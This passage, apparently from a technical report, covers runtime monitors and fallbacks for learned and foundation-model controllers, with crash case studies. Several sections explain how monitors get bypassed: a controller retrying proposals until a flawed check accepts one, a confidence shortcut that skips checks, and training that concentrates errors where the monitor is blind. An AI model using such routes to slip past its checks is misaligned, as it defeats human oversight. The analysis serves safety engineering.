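| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice the pedestrians and vehicles | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

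A developer who measured coverage on the second version and assumed it was the same for the fifth would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre across the traffic levels, but the simulation gave 0.174.

Retraining the controller can change the monitor's coverage, because coverage is an average over different kinds of error. Suppose a controller makes 100 dangerous errors in a certain distance. Ninety-five are easy errors, such as braking late behind a slow car, which the monitor always catches. Five are hard errors, such as cutting a blind corner, which it catches 80 percent of the time. The monitor catches 99 percent of the errors overall, which leaves one accident. Retraining removes all the easy errors but makes the car corner more aggressively, which raises the number of hard errors to ten. The controller now makes a tenth as many errors, but the monitor catches only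 80 percent of them, so there are two accidents.

If the retraining had removed the easy errors without adding hard ones, coverage would still have fallen to 80 percent, but there would still have been only one accident. A fall in coverage therefore does not by itself make the car less safe. The car becomes less safe only if the new version makes more of the errors that the monitor handles badly, which a developer cannot tell from the total number of errors.

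Terrosi and colleagues present their result as proof that the effect can occur, not as an estimate of its frequency. Their car was still crashing every few kilometres, and they trained it only once. Each level of traffic had at most 600 crashes per version, so the smallest difference in the last column could easily be chance, but the drop in coverage is much too large to be. The set-up also favoured the monitor, because its false alarms could not cause accidents. On a real road, a car that brakes for no reason may be hit from behind, and a controller that learns bold but safe manoeuvres could trigger more of this braking.

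Terrosi and colleagues also ask whether training on the monitor's alarms would make the problem worse. The network would learn to avoid the errors that the monitor detects, so the remaining errors would mostly be ones the monitor misses. Neural Simplex trained its network this way, penalizing commands that the monitor rejected. That was safe in simulation because the monitor's model of the system was exact. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends that a monitor ideally be uncorrelated with the techniques used in training, since its main purpose is to catch the failures that training did not remove.

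### Why testing one command at a time fails

Despite the City result, some monitors may not need to be reassessed after every retraining. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) worked out what a monitor has to guarantee for the primary controller to be replaceable. They call this controller a "generator" because it may generate many proposals before the monitor accepts one.

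Developers often certify a monitor by the probability that it wrongly accepts an unsafe command. Suppose this probability is 5 percent for any given command. If the controller makes one proposal per cycle and the fallback takes over after a rejection, the 5 percent figure holds. But many modern planners respond to a rejection by trying something else. If a controller proposes *k* unsafe commands in turn, and the monitor's errors on them are unrelated, the probability that it accepts at least one is

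1 − (1 − α)<sup>*k*</sup>

where α is the error probability for a single command. With α at 5 percent, this is 40 percent after ten proposals and 92 percent after fifty.

This can happen even if the controller isn't malicious. The 5 percent applies to a command chosen without regard to the test, but the command that reaches the motors has already passed it. Retrying therefore selects the commands that the monitor wrongly accepts. If the monitor's errors all had one cause, such as a bad sensor reading, retrying would not increase the risk.

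### Certifying a whole set of commands

Wan and colleagues propose that the monitor instead work out the full set of permitted commands before it considers any proposal. Developers then have to limit the probability that this set contains even one unsafe command. Wan and colleagues call this property setwise soundness.

An unsafe command can reach the motors only if it is in the permitted set, so the probability of carrying one out is at most the probability that the set contains one. A controller with perfect information could pick an unsafe command whenever the set contained one, so in the worst case the two probabilities are equal. No weaker condition would therefore protect against every possible controller.

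For example, suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. Its sensor puts an obstacle 13.5 metres away, with an error of at most 2 metres, so the obstacle may be only 11.5 metres away. The monitor calculates that the car could hold any acceleration up to 2.4 metres per second squared for the next tenth of a second and still stop within 11.5 metres. It will reject every higher value the controller proposes, however many times the controller repeats or changes its proposal.

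The guarantee for a whole mission also requires that the controller has no other route to the motors and that the fallback works. Under these conditions,

probability of breaking a safety rule ≤ Γ + Σε<sub>*t*</sub> + η

where Γ is the probability that the true state ever lies outside the range the monitor considers possible, ε<sub>*t*</sub> is the probability that the calculation of the permitted set goes wrong in cycle *t*, and η is the remaining risk in the design, including the fallback. If the calculation is a fixed procedure with no random sampling, as in the car example, every ε<sub>*t*</sub> is zero. The controller appears nowhere in the formula. A bad one makes the fallback take over more often, but it cannot raise the limit on the risk.

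Developers can therefore retrain or replace the controller without a new safety argument, as long as they leave the state estimate, the calculation and the fallback alone. They could not do this with the monitor in the City simulations. It missed some hazards and braked too late for others, so its coverage depended on how often each version of the controller got into such situations.

This condition is hard to meet in practice because the range for the state has to hold for all its variables together and for the whole mission. If a designer estimates 13 variables with unrelated errors, and each range is right 95 percent of the time, all 13 are right together only 51 percent of the time. The range must also hold whichever controller is driving. Wan and colleagues warn that some statistical methods calibrate the range on journeys made with one controller, which does not guarantee that it holds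 for another.

A developer can also undo the guarantee with a shortcut that lets the monitor skip its check whenever the controller reports high confidence. A controller that always reports high confidence would then never be checked.

If a neural network also supplies the monitor's estimate of where the obstacles are, retraining that network changes Γ, and the developer has to justify Γ again. Wan and colleagues prove theorems but report no experiments, so their work does not show how many machines have a state estimate good enough for the theorems to apply.

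### What no monitor can decide

They also prove a limit on what any monitor can achieve with imperfect sensors. Suppose the road ahead is either empty or has a pedestrian hidden in fog, and driving on is safe only if it is empty. Let β be the probability that the monitor refuses to let the car drive on when the road is empty, and α the probability that it permits an unsafe command when the pedestrian is there. Let δ measure how different the sensor readings are in the two cases, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. Then

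α + β + δ ≥ 1

If the sensor readings are identical with and without the pedestrian, a monitor that lets the car continue on an empty road 90 percent of the time will also let it continue towards the pedestrian 90 percent of the time. If δ is 0.6 and the monitor still stops the car on an empty road only 10 percent of the time, α, the chance that it lets the car continue towards the pedestrian, is at least 30 percent. Better software cannot lower these figures, because the proof depends only on the sensor readings.

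A designer can still make the car safe by fencing pedestrians off the road, making the car drive slowly enough to be safe in both cases, or having the fallback take over. A better sensor would raise δ. A second sensor of a different type may also raise it, but only if its readings differ between the two cases when the first sensor's do not.

### Arguing from these quantities

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the templates by Bloomfield and colleagues, claims about the learned component, the monitor and the fallback each have their own evidence. The developer has to justify independence as part of a further claim that the three work together. The templates also record "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might be false. For a shared cause of failure, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest using different input data or a different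 computer, or accepting some dependence and allowing for it in the calculation.

One of their examples has two cameras that each detect 85 percent of vehicles. If their misses are independent, both cameras miss the same vehicle about 2 percent of the time. That rises to about 6 percent if a low sun dazzles both cameras at once and accounts for a third of each one's misses. Each camera's own record would be unchanged, so only data on joint failures would reveal the difference.

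For a whole vehicle, the accident rate is roughly

λ(1 − *c*) + *fh*

where λ is the rate of dangerous errors by the primary controller, *c* is the monitor's coverage, *f* is the rate of needless handovers and *h* is the probability that a needless handover causes an accident. If the controller makes one dangerous error in 1,000 hours and coverage is 99 percent, the first term is one accident in 100,000 hours. If a needless handover happens every 10 hours and one in 10,000 causes an accident, the second term is just as large. Half of the accidents would then come from the protection.

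Measuring λ and *c* separately may save less testing than it seems to. To show with 95 percent confidence that coverage is at least 99 percent, testers need about 300 dangerous errors without a miss. At one error per 1,000 hours, this takes 300,000 hours, as long as the accident-free driving needed to test the complete vehicle for a rate of one accident in 100,000 hours. Measuring separately saves time only if testers can stage the dangerous situations, and staged situations give the right coverage only if they occur in the same proportions as the controller's own errors. Retraining changes those proportions and may make them harder to measure, because a controller that makes a tenth as many errors takes ten times as long to produce 300.

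Developers therefore need several kinds of data, and some of it expires when they retrain:

| What the safety case needs | Where the data can come from | After retraining the primary controller |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of dangerous errors | Road tests and simulation | Measure again |
| Coverage | Staged hazards and simulation, in realistic proportions | Measure again, unless the monitor is setwise sound |
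| Accidents from needless handovers | Road tests and simulated traffic | Measure again, because a new driving style may trigger more alarms |
| Joint failures | Analysis of shared parts, and records of simultaneous failures | Check again |
| Reliability of the fallback | Proof and conventional tests | Still valid if the recovery region covers every state where it may take over |

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes three measures suited to a safety case. Safety gain is how much the monitor reduces danger, residual hazard is the danger that remains, and availability cost is the useful operation lost. The City simulations show why a safety case should not rely on safety gain alone. Averaged over the traffic levels, the monitor prevented 0.45 crashes per kilometre with the second version and 0.24 with the fifth. Most of that decline occurred because the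 fifth version caused fewer crashes to prevent, but the residual hazard also rose from 0.15 to 0.17 crashes per kilometre.

A monitor that uses the network's own signals needs extra work after retraining. Bloomfield and colleagues describe networks that learn to output a confidence value along with each answer. Engineers have to find a safe threshold for this value by testing, and they have to find it again after any change to the network. Alternatively, a monitor can make small changes to the input and observe how often the answer changes. This method does not depend on the network's internals, so it suits systems that developers update often, though they may still need evidence that the measure works for the new version.

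Delaying an update can be dangerous too, for example if the old version has a known flaw. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest releasing a new version to a few vehicles first. This can reveal gross mistakes, but it provides little evidence about rare ones. If 100 cars each drove 10 hours a day for a month, they would drive 30,000 hours in total. At one accident per 100,000 hours, the developer would expect 0.3 accidents, or 0.6 if the update had doubled the rate. The developer could not tell from so few accidents whether the rate had doubled.

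## How have monitors and fallbacks performed in aircraft and road vehicles?

In May 2016 a student pilot in a US Air Force F-16 passed out while turning at nearly 9 g over Arizona. The aircraft went into a dive and dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An instructor flying nearby called three times for the student to recover. At about the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over, rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues open their tutorial on runtime assurance with this rescue, although the primary controller was a human rather than a learned component.

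### The F-16's last-moment pull-up

Auto GCAS repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover immediately, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. It takes over when the path would pass too close to the ground. This is the same test as in the car and wall example, but with a map instead of a distance sensor. The fallback is a single manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls to wings level and then pulls up. The pilot then resumes control.

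Its designers required it, in order of priority, to do no harm, to avoid impeding the pilot, and to prevent a crash. It therefore waits to intervene until an alert pilot would already have pulled up. Fighter pilots often dive at the ground on purpose, and they would soon come to dislike a system that interrupted them.

Suppose an aircraft is diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres per second, so it loses 125 metres of height every second. It takes one second to roll its wings level, then pulls up with an acceleration of 40 metres per second squared. The pull-up follows a curve with a radius of 250² / 40, or about 1,560 metres, so the aircraft loses another 1,560 × (1 − cos 30°), or about 210 metres, before it stops descending. Auto GCAS would therefore have to act at about 335 metres plus a safety margin. Acting three seconds earlier would mean acting at about 710 metres, where a pilot practising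 an attack might still be diving deliberately.

The system acts so late that there is little room for a failed recovery. In the 2016 case, the manoeuvre began at 8,760 feet and 652 knots, according to Fighter Sweep, a military aviation site. Air Combat Command reports that flight testing ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure. If the staged dives resembled real ones, the 3/*T* rule puts the failure rate below about one in 560 pull-ups.

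*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated page from the Air Force Research Laboratory, credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. This is the most recent official count. An earlier count from the laboratory was 10 aircraft and 11 pilots.

There is much less evidence on needless activations. A writer for Fighter Sweep interviewed current and former F-16 pilots and had yet to meet one who disliked the system. Pilots can also override it, according to the trade site Defence Blog. Neither source gives a rate of needless activations.

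Auto GCAS had advantages that few monitors of learned components share. The ground doesn't move, engineers can map it in advance, and the fallback has to work for only a few seconds. Auto GCAS's coverage might change if a neural network were flying the aircraft, because a network's errors may differ from those of a distracted or unconscious pilot. In Terrosi and colleagues' simulations, the monitor's coverage did change.

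### Learned agents on the X-62A

The Air Force has flown learned controllers on the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. Four teams supplied dogfighting agents in a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, a page by one of the developers, describes training the primary controller by reinforcement learning, with millions of simulated dogfights a day.

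The Air Current, an aviation news service, reports that the AI had control under tightly constrained conditions. Engineers upgraded the aircraft's computers in 2022 to run machine-learning models but left its core system of "safety trips" unchanged. That system, first proved in the late 1990s, monitors more than 200 limits. According to AFRL, the agents in the early flights fought simulated opponents with simulated weapons and had to stay within the boundaries of real airspace.

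Safety pilots on board could also disengage the AI independently. Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, reports that the pilots never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights. On 3 May 2024 the Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, flew in the front seat while agents responded to a simulated threat. The Air Force Test Center's *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards* states that neither Kendall nor the safety pilot touched the controls.

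These reports count interventions by pilots but don't say how many runs ended in an automatic safety trip, which would reveal more about the agents and the monitor. When a pilot didn't intervene, the agent may have flown well, or the limits may have stopped it before the pilot needed to. If no trip occurred at all, the flights, like NASA's with the F-15, did not test whether the monitor could contain a dangerous agent.

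In a DARPA release reprinted by SpaceWar, the programme manager, Ryan Hefron, reported no major issues but some differences from the simulations used to train the agents. Even if fifty dogfights passed without incident, the agents could still make a dangerous error in 6 percent of dogfights. The Air Force has kept people on board as the last fallback. Test pilots could still disengage the agent when Lockheed Martin tested missile-evasion software on the X-62A, according to The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026).

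### The YFQ-42A crash

The YFQ-42A, a prototype drone meant to fly alongside crewed fighters, has no safety pilot on board. On 6 April 2026 one crashed shortly after take-off in California. No one was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. Its maker, General Atomics, and the Air Force traced the crash to an autopilot that miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, according to the company's *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026). General Atomics changed the software, and flights resumed in May.

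No published source establishes that this autopilot was learned. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (2026) describes it as a new, high-performance autopilot developed for the prototype. It is separate from the software that carries out mission commands. General Atomics' *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* describes an earlier test in which another company's autonomy software took instructions from a person on the ground for more than four hours.

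Sha would have backed up a new, high-performance controller with a simpler, proven one. It is not publicly known whether the drone had such a fallback. On the day of the crash, a company spokesman said that "established procedures and safeguards worked as intended" (quoted in DC Newsroom's blog post *Collaborative Combat Aircraft suffers 'mishap' shortly after takeoff*, 2026). He added that there were no injuries, so the safeguards may simply have been rules that kept people out of the way.

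A fallback autopilot, if there was one, may have used the same wrong figures for weight and balance, which would make this a common-cause failure. If there was none, the crash is not evidence of how well such fallbacks work. In Defense One's *General Atomics resumes drone-wingman flights after mishap* (2026), Colonel Timothy Helfrich, the Air Force officer in charge of the programme, defended accepting risk in testing instead of in operations. That policy is reasonable for an uncrewed aircraft over a desert, but it gives developers less reason to fit a second controller to a prototype.

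### Uber in Tempe: one second without braking

Public roads don't offer the same freedom. On the night of 18 March 2018 an Uber test car, a modified Volvo XC90 driving itself at about 45 mph, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator sat behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

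| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Response of the car's software |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects the pedestrian, classed as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | about 44.7 | Class alternates between "other" and "vehicle" |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Classed as a bicycle, first as stationary and then as travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Classed as "other", partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
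| 1.2 | 43.2 | Classed as a bicycle in the car's path; the software suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | An alert sounds and the car plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The NTSB's account does not make clear whether the classifier was learned, but the faults it describes were in rules that people had written. Each time the object's class changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, which showed it moving steadily across the road. The software also had no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. A separate monitor that ignored classes and tracked only positions might have had several seconds' warning.

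The one-second delay was a precaution against false alarms. The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking by more than 5 metres per second squared each second. It then delayed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told investigators it feared that the car would make extreme manoeuvres to avoid hazards that didn't exist. The fear was understandable, since most alarms are false when real hazards are rare. In the previous 18 months, Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB's figures don't show how many of those 25 followed needless braking.

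The recorded speeds allow an estimate of the delay's effect. When the emergency began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. If it had immediately braked at 7 metres per second squared, it would have hit the pedestrian at about 18 mph. A second later it had less than 4 metres left, and the same braking would have reduced its speed only to about 37 mph. The limit on how quickly braking could build up mattered just as much, because with that limit the impact speed would have been about 35 mph even without the delay.

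After the delay, the software would brake at its permitted maximum only if that would avoid the collision entirely. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, rather than brake hard to reduce the force of the impact. Uber later changed the software to brake hard in that case too.

The design relied on the operator as its fallback in an emergency but gave no alert when the delay began. The operator had been looking down towards a phone for about five of the last six seconds, and for 34 percent of the time the car was moving during the trip. The NTSB named this distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators as contributing factors. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But that operator would have had to spot the pedestrian without the car's help, because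 its only alert came a fifth of a second before impact.

Volvo had built the car with another monitor and fallback, an emergency braking system that could recognise pedestrians, but it switched off automatically whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and because the brake unit had no way to prioritise commands if both systems sent them. A Simplex switching rule is designed to solve the second problem.

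Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17, usually because it slowed enough for the pedestrian to get clear, and hit the pedestrian at under 10 mph in the other three. However, Volvo was testing its own system, and the simulation assumed perfect sensors. When the simulated braking began, the car was also going slightly faster than 43 mph, the system's stated limit for pedestrians. Even so, the NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it. Uber afterwards made Volvo's system available during automated driving.

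### Cruise in San Francisco: the wrong safe state

Five years later, a car with no one on board caused harm by carrying out its fallback. On 2 October 2023 a human-driven Nissan struck a pedestrian at a junction in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. Less than a tenth of a second later it set off again to pull over, which was its fallback, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

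Cruise's self-driving cars used machine learning for part of the driving. *Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2023), an investigation for Cruise by the engineering firm Exponent, describes a deep-learning model that predicted how other road users would move. A separate collision detection system chose what to do after an impact. The report describes this system in terms of thresholds and severity levels, which suggests that it used written rules, but much of the design is redacted.

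That system could order an emergency stop, in which the car stayed where it was, or a pullover out of traffic. The choice depended partly on where on the car the impact had occurred, which the system inferred from the tracks of nearby objects just before the collision. The pedestrian was lying so close in front of the car that its laser scanners detected only a raised leg. The system wrongly placed her at the side, classified the collision as less severe than a frontal one and ordered a pullover. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software did not recognise the car's position as an acceptable stopping place.

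Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault behind these events. Cruise had designed its fallbacks for such faults. The car monitored its own parts and ranked its remaining ability to drive in five levels. With a minor malfunction it could finish the day's work, with a more serious one it would pull over, and if it lost its main driving functions it would stop quickly in its lane. The monitoring checked for broken equipment but not whether the car had correctly interpreted what had just happened.

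One of them still stopped the car about four seconds after it began to pull over. The trapped pedestrian resisted the car's movement, and one rear wheel's rotation drifted out of step with the others, which triggered the stop. The pullover might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet, according to the law firm's report quoted in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024). Comparing wheel rotation is a crude check that doesn't require recognizing people, but it caught an error that the cameras and laser scanners missed, even though the pedestrian's legs were visible to a side camera throughout.

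The assumption that a pullover leads to a safe state failed. The car was seeking what the industry calls a minimal risk condition, but Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that the term means only a stable stop and doesn't guarantee the lowest risk. Cruise had reasons to prefer pulling over. Its stranded cars had blocked traffic and obstructed emergency crews, and the company was under public pressure about it. But whether a pullover is safe depends on where the injured person is. The car decided to pull over using the same perception that had just lost track of her, so the fallback and the primary controller had a common-cause failure.

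Koopman argues that the car should have waited briefly for remote staff, who connected within five seconds of the impact but found it already moving. Blocking a lane for a few seconds would have been a minor inconvenience after hitting something that the software presumed might be a person. Remote staff would not have helped with the first impact, but Exponent calculates that the car could have avoided it by braking no later than 0.78 seconds beforehand, just as the pedestrian landed in its lane. The car braked 0.25 seconds before impact. Exponent emphasises that a human driver would probably have hit her too, while Koopman observes that superhuman reaction times are a common argument for self-driving cars.

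Cruise recalled the software in all 950 driverless systems. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) states that the car would have remained stationary with the update, and estimates that the old software could cause a similar collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Ordinary test driving would be unlikely to expose a fault that rare. Uber's fleet had similarly driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the fatal crash.

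### What selected cases can prove

Investigators learned of the dragging in San Francisco later than they should have. According to Koopman, who drew on two reports that Cruise commissioned, the company showed reporters a video that ended at the moment of impact. Its first two written reports to the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, omitted the dragging, although more than 100 employees knew of it. California suspended the company's permits, partly because it had failed to disclose the dragging. Exponent, which wrote one of the commissioned reports, relied on data from Cruise and could not guarantee that it was complete. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, notes that the other report, by a law firm, contains nothing on internal discussions at General Motors, which was also the firm's client. Koopman recommends assuming that both reports show Cruise in the best possible light.

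Other records are selective in less deliberate ways. The Air Force announces when Auto GCAS saves an F-16, but a needless pull-up on a training flight is not publicized. Road vehicle records have the opposite bias, because investigators examine crashes, while a well-timed emergency stop usually leaves no public record. Comparing the two published records would therefore make aircraft monitors look better than the evidence warrants.

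Official totals often lack the figures needed to calculate a rate. When NHTSA closed its Cruise investigation, it had 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians. Five were collisions and three caused injuries. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) gives no mileage, and Cruise identified the reports itself. AFRL states that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of the crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground. If the 11 rescued aircraft were the only ones in such danger, 11 rescues would show with 95 percent confidence only that the system prevents at least 76 percent of these crashes. Any failures would lower that figure, and AFRL's count does not include failures.

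Counting a rescue requires a judgement about what would have happened without the system. That judgement is easy when the pilot is unconscious and the aircraft is diving at 652 knots, but a distracted pilot might have looked up in time. Claims that a system could have prevented a past crash are even weaker evidence. A squadron commander quoted by Air Force Reserve Command said that Auto GCAS could have saved two men who died in an F-16 in 2001, and Volvo's simulations support a similar claim about the Tempe crash. Both claims are plausible, but neither counts as a success in service.

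A single accident can still disprove a general assumption. The Tempe crash showed that a person in the driver's seat may not be available as a fallback, and the San Francisco crash showed that a manoeuvre intended to reduce risk can injure someone. We cannot tell from either crash how often such failures happen, or whether the same cars would have done more harm with a different monitor.

A comparison group would make it possible to measure the benefit of Auto GCAS without judging each rescue. The Air Force may come closest to having one, because it could fit the system only to F-16s with compatible digital computers. F-16s with and without the system could therefore have been flying in the same years, and analysts could compare how often each group crashed into the ground per flight hour. They would have to correct for differences in aircraft age, missions and pilots, and they would need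 many flight hours because these crashes are rare even without the system.

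## Can the same design protect systems run by foundation models?

A foundation model is a large neural network that developers train on broad data and use for many tasks. The language models behind chatbots are the best-known examples, and engineers now connect such models to robots, vehicles and other software. A foundation model may produce a destination, a sentence or an instruction to another program, whereas the controllers in earlier designs mostly produced numbers, such as a rudder angle, many times a second.

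In principle, the design works in much the same way when the controller is a foundation model, because the monitor checks what state a command would lead to, regardless of how the controller produced it. But the rule for switching to the fallback requires a state that the monitor can measure, a definition of which states are unsafe, and a fallback that is safe to invoke at any moment. Foundation models are general enough to work in settings where some of these are missing.

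### A robot, a software agent and a conversation

Suppose a language model directs a delivery robot around a hospital. The robot measures its speed and its distance from obstacles, a collision counts as unsafe, and the fallback is to brake. The monitor can compare stopping distance with free distance, as it did for the car heading for a wall. But this only protects against collisions. The monitor would not intervene if the model sent the robot to deliver medicine to the wrong patient.

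The three requirements become harder to meet as the work moves away from physical motion:

| Requirement | Mobile robot | Software agent | Assistant in conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable state | Position, speed, distance to obstacles | Files, permissions, a log of past actions | The text so far, but the user's mood and intentions only by inference |
| Definition of unsafe | Contact with a person or object | Forbidden operations, such as deleting records | "Harmful", which depends on the user and on later events |
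| Fallback | Brake, unless something is about to hit the robot | Refuse the operation, unless a related one is half finished | Refuse, give a prepared reply or call a person |

*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) describes a conversation in the terms of control theory. The state *s* is everything that affects what happens next, including the dialogue so far and the model's internal activity. The model's reply is an action *a*, and ξ stands for everything unpredictable, including the user's reaction. The next state is *f*(*s*, *a*, ξ), and a reply is admissible only if this state is safe for every ξ that the designer considers possible.

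Engineers could measure how wind, the unpredictable factor, affected Gillula and Tomlin's quadrotor. Nobody has an equation for how people respond to a sentence, and if the designer allows for every conceivable reaction, almost no reply counts as safe.

Ramnauth and colleagues give the example of a user who tells a mental-health assistant that nobody would care if they disappeared. A reply that suggests getting some rest and returning to the matter tomorrow is polite and contains nothing forbidden, but it may leave a person in crisis without help, and recovery may be much harder by the next message. Like the car two feet from the wall, the assistant has broken no rule yet. Unlike in the car's case, the monitor cannot calculate a stopping distance, and the simplest fallback, a refusal or silence, could make things worse.

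### What model guardrails lack

Developers restrain foundation models mainly through training, written instructions and separate classifiers that screen inputs and outputs. Ramnauth and colleagues argue that these guardrails make bad behaviour rarer but seldom rule it out. Unlike Simplex-style robots, foundation-model systems typically lack "certified operating regions" and verified fallbacks with formally specified switching conditions.

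The contrast is less sharp for a single reply, because a classifier can block a message before the user sees it, much as ELEKTRA's safety channel blocked a green signal. But ELEKTRA's engineers had a railway rulebook and knew that a red signal was safe, whereas a moderation classifier learns its categories from labelled examples, and a refusal is not safe in every conversation. Classifiers that check one message at a time can also miss a conversation that deteriorates gradually.

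Ramnauth and colleagues built the Grounded Observer to address this drift. One model proposes replies, and a separate observer scores them against written rules. Suppose a rule requires an empathy score of at least 0.50 when the user seems frustrated, and the designer tolerates a shortfall of up to 0.05. The observer accepts a reply that scores 0.47 but rejects one that scores 0.21. After a rejection, it either sends the model feedback on what was wrong and requests another attempt, or uses a prepared fallback.

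This gives the monitor a boundary and a distance from it, but the distance is an estimate from text. There is no proof that the fallback could still rescue a conversation that scores 0.50. Repeated attempts also create the problem Wan and colleagues identified, because each new proposal is another chance for the monitor to accept a bad one. The feedback may make this worse by showing the model how to raise its score. The design allows a limit on the number of attempts, which reduces the risk.

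The group has used versions of the observer in three robots: one that makes small talk, one that trains autistic adults in conversation at home, and one that helps upset children calm down at school. The home robot skipped a session if its camera detected several people and its microphone suggested that they were talking to each other. This rule is the closest to a conventional switching rule, because the robot could estimate what it needed to know with sensors and waiting did little harm. At the school, a higher-level observer chose between activities. It could move from conversation to a breathing exercise when a child became fixated on a topic, or stop prompting a child who kept refusing to answer.

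Ramnauth and colleagues call these deployments existence proofs and do not claim to have validated the design. They do not report how often the observer missed harmful replies or blocked good ones. A version that would simulate the user's next few responses before approving a reply is still a proposal.

### Simplex around a foundation model

The case for this design is stronger in physical systems. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose a Simplex layer for vehicles, drones and robots that use foundation models. The foundation model would help to interpret the scene and suggest plans, but would not control the system directly. Its interpretation would go into a "symbolic world model", an explicit record of objects, positions and relationships that ordinary software can check.

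A monitor would check this record against safety conditions. If a single proposed action broke a condition, a shield would reject or modify it. If the assumptions behind the whole plan failed, for example because the camera data were too uncertain, a verified controller would take over and brake, hover or continue at restricted speed. Engineers would set some of the monitor's thresholds by testing the system near its limits. Zheng and colleagues stress that thresholds found this way are not formal guarantees.

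The record makes rules much easier to write. A monitor can check "no pedestrian within five metres" against a list of objects, but not directly against millions of pixels. The check still fails if perception leaves a pedestrian off the list, so Zheng and colleagues want every entry to include its uncertainty and origin. They also describe a "specification bottleneck": a monitor cannot check an instruction such as "select a safe landing site" until someone defines acceptable slope, clearance and uncertainty. A foundation model could draft these definitions, but independent tools and people would have to check them.

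The proposal is a research agenda and reports no experiment of its own. Its example of learned navigation comes from *Real-Time Reachability for Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Autonomous Navigation*, in which Potteiger, Manzanas-Lopez and colleagues (2025) protected a controller trained by reinforcement learning, not a foundation model. A conventional planner sets a series of waypoints, and the learned controller flies a simulated quadcopter towards them. Every tenth of a second, the protective software considers up to five intermediate targets, starting with the one nearest the next waypoint. For each target, it calculates a series of boxes that should contain the quadcopter's positions over the next second. It selects the first target whose boxes touch no obstacle.

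The tests used 1,000 pairs of start and finish points in a simulated neighbourhood that the controller had not seen in training:

| Obstacles | Protection | Runs that failed | Average time of successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | None | 33.8% | 13.5 s |
| Stationary | Reachability check | 0% | 18.0 s |
| Moving | None | 57.0% | 12.9 s |
| Moving | Reachability check | 6.6% | 19.7 s |

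The improvement is large, and the software ran on a small onboard computer without missing a deadline. By the 3/*T* rule, the perfect result with stationary obstacles puts the failure rate below about 0.3 percent. These results don't prove the system safe. To save time, the software calculates the controller's command only for the centre of each box, so the real quadcopter could leave the predicted area. A clear path for one second also doesn't show that the quadcopter could stop or turn away afterwards, which a recovery region would guarantee.

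There is also no separate fallback controller. If all five targets fail the check, Potteiger and colleagues state that "external intervention is needed". These cases are counted as failures in the table, along with collisions and runs that took too long. Hovering would be an obvious fallback among stationary obstacles, but the moving ones crossed the flight path at half a metre per second and could hit a quadcopter hovering in their way, so a safe fallback would also have to move the quadcopter.

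### GURU: a check at every level

In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) apply the Simplex pattern to a system of many cooperating agents. Their company, MSBAI, built GURU to automate engineering and operations tasks such as simulating airflow and tracking satellites. Planning agents choose a sequence of steps, action agents turn each step into a specific decision, and navigation agents operate the software that carries it out.

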